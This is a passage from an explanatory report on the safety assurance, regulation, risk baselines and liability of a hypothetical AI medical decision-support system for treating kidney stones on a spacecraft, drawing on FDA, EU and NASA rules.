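Critics say that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this criticism alongside a lack of guidance on building good arguments and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

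This bias can be deadly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

The usual reply is that a separate team should try to refute the case. For the kidney stone system, the team could assume that the system will kill a patient and look for the most likely way that would happen. They would ask for the recordings of the excluded pair of astronauts, run the diagnostic software on patients with appendicitis, and give the lithotripsy device to someone who had slept only three hours. The developers would have to answer each objection with evidence, narrower limits or a change to the system.

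This should work much better than a review by the developers' own colleagues, provided that the challengers have their own budget and can delay the system's launch. It isn't a complete solution, because challengers with the same training as the developers may share their blind spots, and an agency with a launch date to meet may choose challengers who are easy to satisfy. It would also help to write down beforehand which findings would require withdrawing the case, such as two missed infections in 100 simulated patients.

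### Rules written for places with doctors

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January and still listed as final in September, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
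3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The kidney stone system would fail the first condition because it analyses ultrasound. It could also fail the third, because the FDA treats software as a device if it advises caregivers who aren't health professionals. In an emergency it would fail the fourth as well, because the FDA considers even a professional unlikely to have enough time to review urgent advice independently, and says that time pressure increases automation bias.

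Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined which decisions count as time-critical. This would matter on a spacecraft, because an hour is plenty of time to ask a colleague in a hospital but barely enough to get an answer from Earth.

A company can still sell software that fails a condition, but the software counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence of safety first. The agency's review partly makes up for the missing clinician, but it happens before launch, so it can't catch a mistake about a particular patient.

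Two other FDA guidance documents cover functions the system might gain later. The first, from 2023, concerns closed-loop controllers and would be relevant if the system adjusted a drip according to blood pressure. In it, the FDA asks developers to plan for faulty sensors and for the handover to a human operator, which assumes an operator who can take over. The FDA finalised the second in December 2024. It lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes to an AI model, along with the tests each change must pass. This would suit updates that engineers test on Earth and send to the ship. It would be much harder to apply to a model that retrains itself on board, because the crew would have to run the tests.

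In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and make human oversight possible. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a revision has moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, which generally include medical devices. A medical officer could be named as the human overseer, but the Act also calls for overseers to have the necessary competence and training.

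NASA's rules come closest to this setting. Its health standard requires planners to base each mission's medical system on that mission's risks. *Exploration Medical Capability Clinical Decision Support System Architecture Recommendation* (Pletcher and Krihak, 2023) presents decision support as a step towards the medical autonomy that the standard requires. But the standard doesn't appear to set a required level of accuracy for such software. NASA's software rules require engineers to trace each safety requirement to a test, and the most critical projects also need independent checks. This tracing works well for a dose limit but less well for a language model, because nobody wrote a requirement for each answer the model can give.

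### Better than what?

Whether the kidney stone system seems safe enough depends on what its developers compare it with. Suppose the risk of death or a lost kidney is 2% per case when the crew uses the system. The last column shows roughly how many patients in a row the system would have to treat without serious harm to show that it is safer than each alternative.

| Alternative | Risk per case | Verdict on the system | Patients needed |
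|---|---|---|---|
| Physician in a hospital on Earth | 0.2% | Ten times as dangerous | 1,500 |
| Same crew with a paper protocol and late advice | 3% | A third less dangerous | 100 |
| No care | 10% | 80% less dangerous | 30 |

When deciding whether to take the system, it should be compared with the paper protocol rather than with a physician, because the crew can't bring a hospital. Rejecting the system for being worse than a hospital would leave the crew with the protocol and a higher risk. The comparison with a physician still shows how much danger the mission adds and gives astronauts a fairer idea of what they are agreeing to.

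Comparison with no care is too easy a test. A system with a 9% risk would pass it despite being three times as dangerous as the paper protocol. Developers could also stop testing after 30 patients by arguing that anything is better than nothing. But a crew can always provide some care, even if it's only painkillers and water. Many small stones also pass without treatment, and for those patients doing nothing could be safer than lithotripsy.

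The fairest comparison is therefore with the same caregiver using the same drugs, a good paper protocol and whatever advice can arrive in time. But this makes the software easier to approve if the agency trains its medical officers badly or writes a poor protocol, which is a reason to keep a fixed upper limit as well, such as the 2% in the top claim. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues add that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent non-autonomous one, so a direct comparison may not be a good way to judge whether the system is safe enough.

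### Accepting the risk and paying for mistakes

Even a good safety case leaves some risk, and the developer shouldn't accept it for the crew. Under NASA's management rules, the manager responsible for a mission formally accepts a risk to human safety, the agency's independent technical authorities have to agree, and the people who will take the risk have to consent. For the kidney stone system, those authorities should include the medical authority. The astronauts should see both the top claim and the list of remaining doubts, including the 44-patient trial and the untested drain.

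Accepting a risk is different from being liable for the harm, and no court appears to have ruled on medical AI on a spacecraft. A civilian astronaut employed by NASA would normally claim compensation as an injured federal employee and couldn't sue the government for negligence. The astronaut or their family might sue the company that made the software. A 1988 US Supreme Court decision about a military helicopter protects contractors from some of these lawsuits if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about. It's unclear whether a court would apply this to a language model, whose behaviour is hard to specify precisely. In the EU, new product liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 8 December 2026.

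The medical officer is the person most likely to feel responsible for a wrong diagnosis and the least able to detect it. If the agency told the officer to follow the software, holding the officer personally liable for doing so would be unfair. The agency could agree before launch to cover claims against the officer for following it.

Liability could also make the assurance case less honest, because lawyers may want developers to record fewer doubts. A written doubt can protect a contractor by showing that it warned NASA, but it can also help a dead astronaut's family prove that the contractor knew about a defect. A fund that paid injured astronauts or their families without requiring proof of fault would reduce that pressure.
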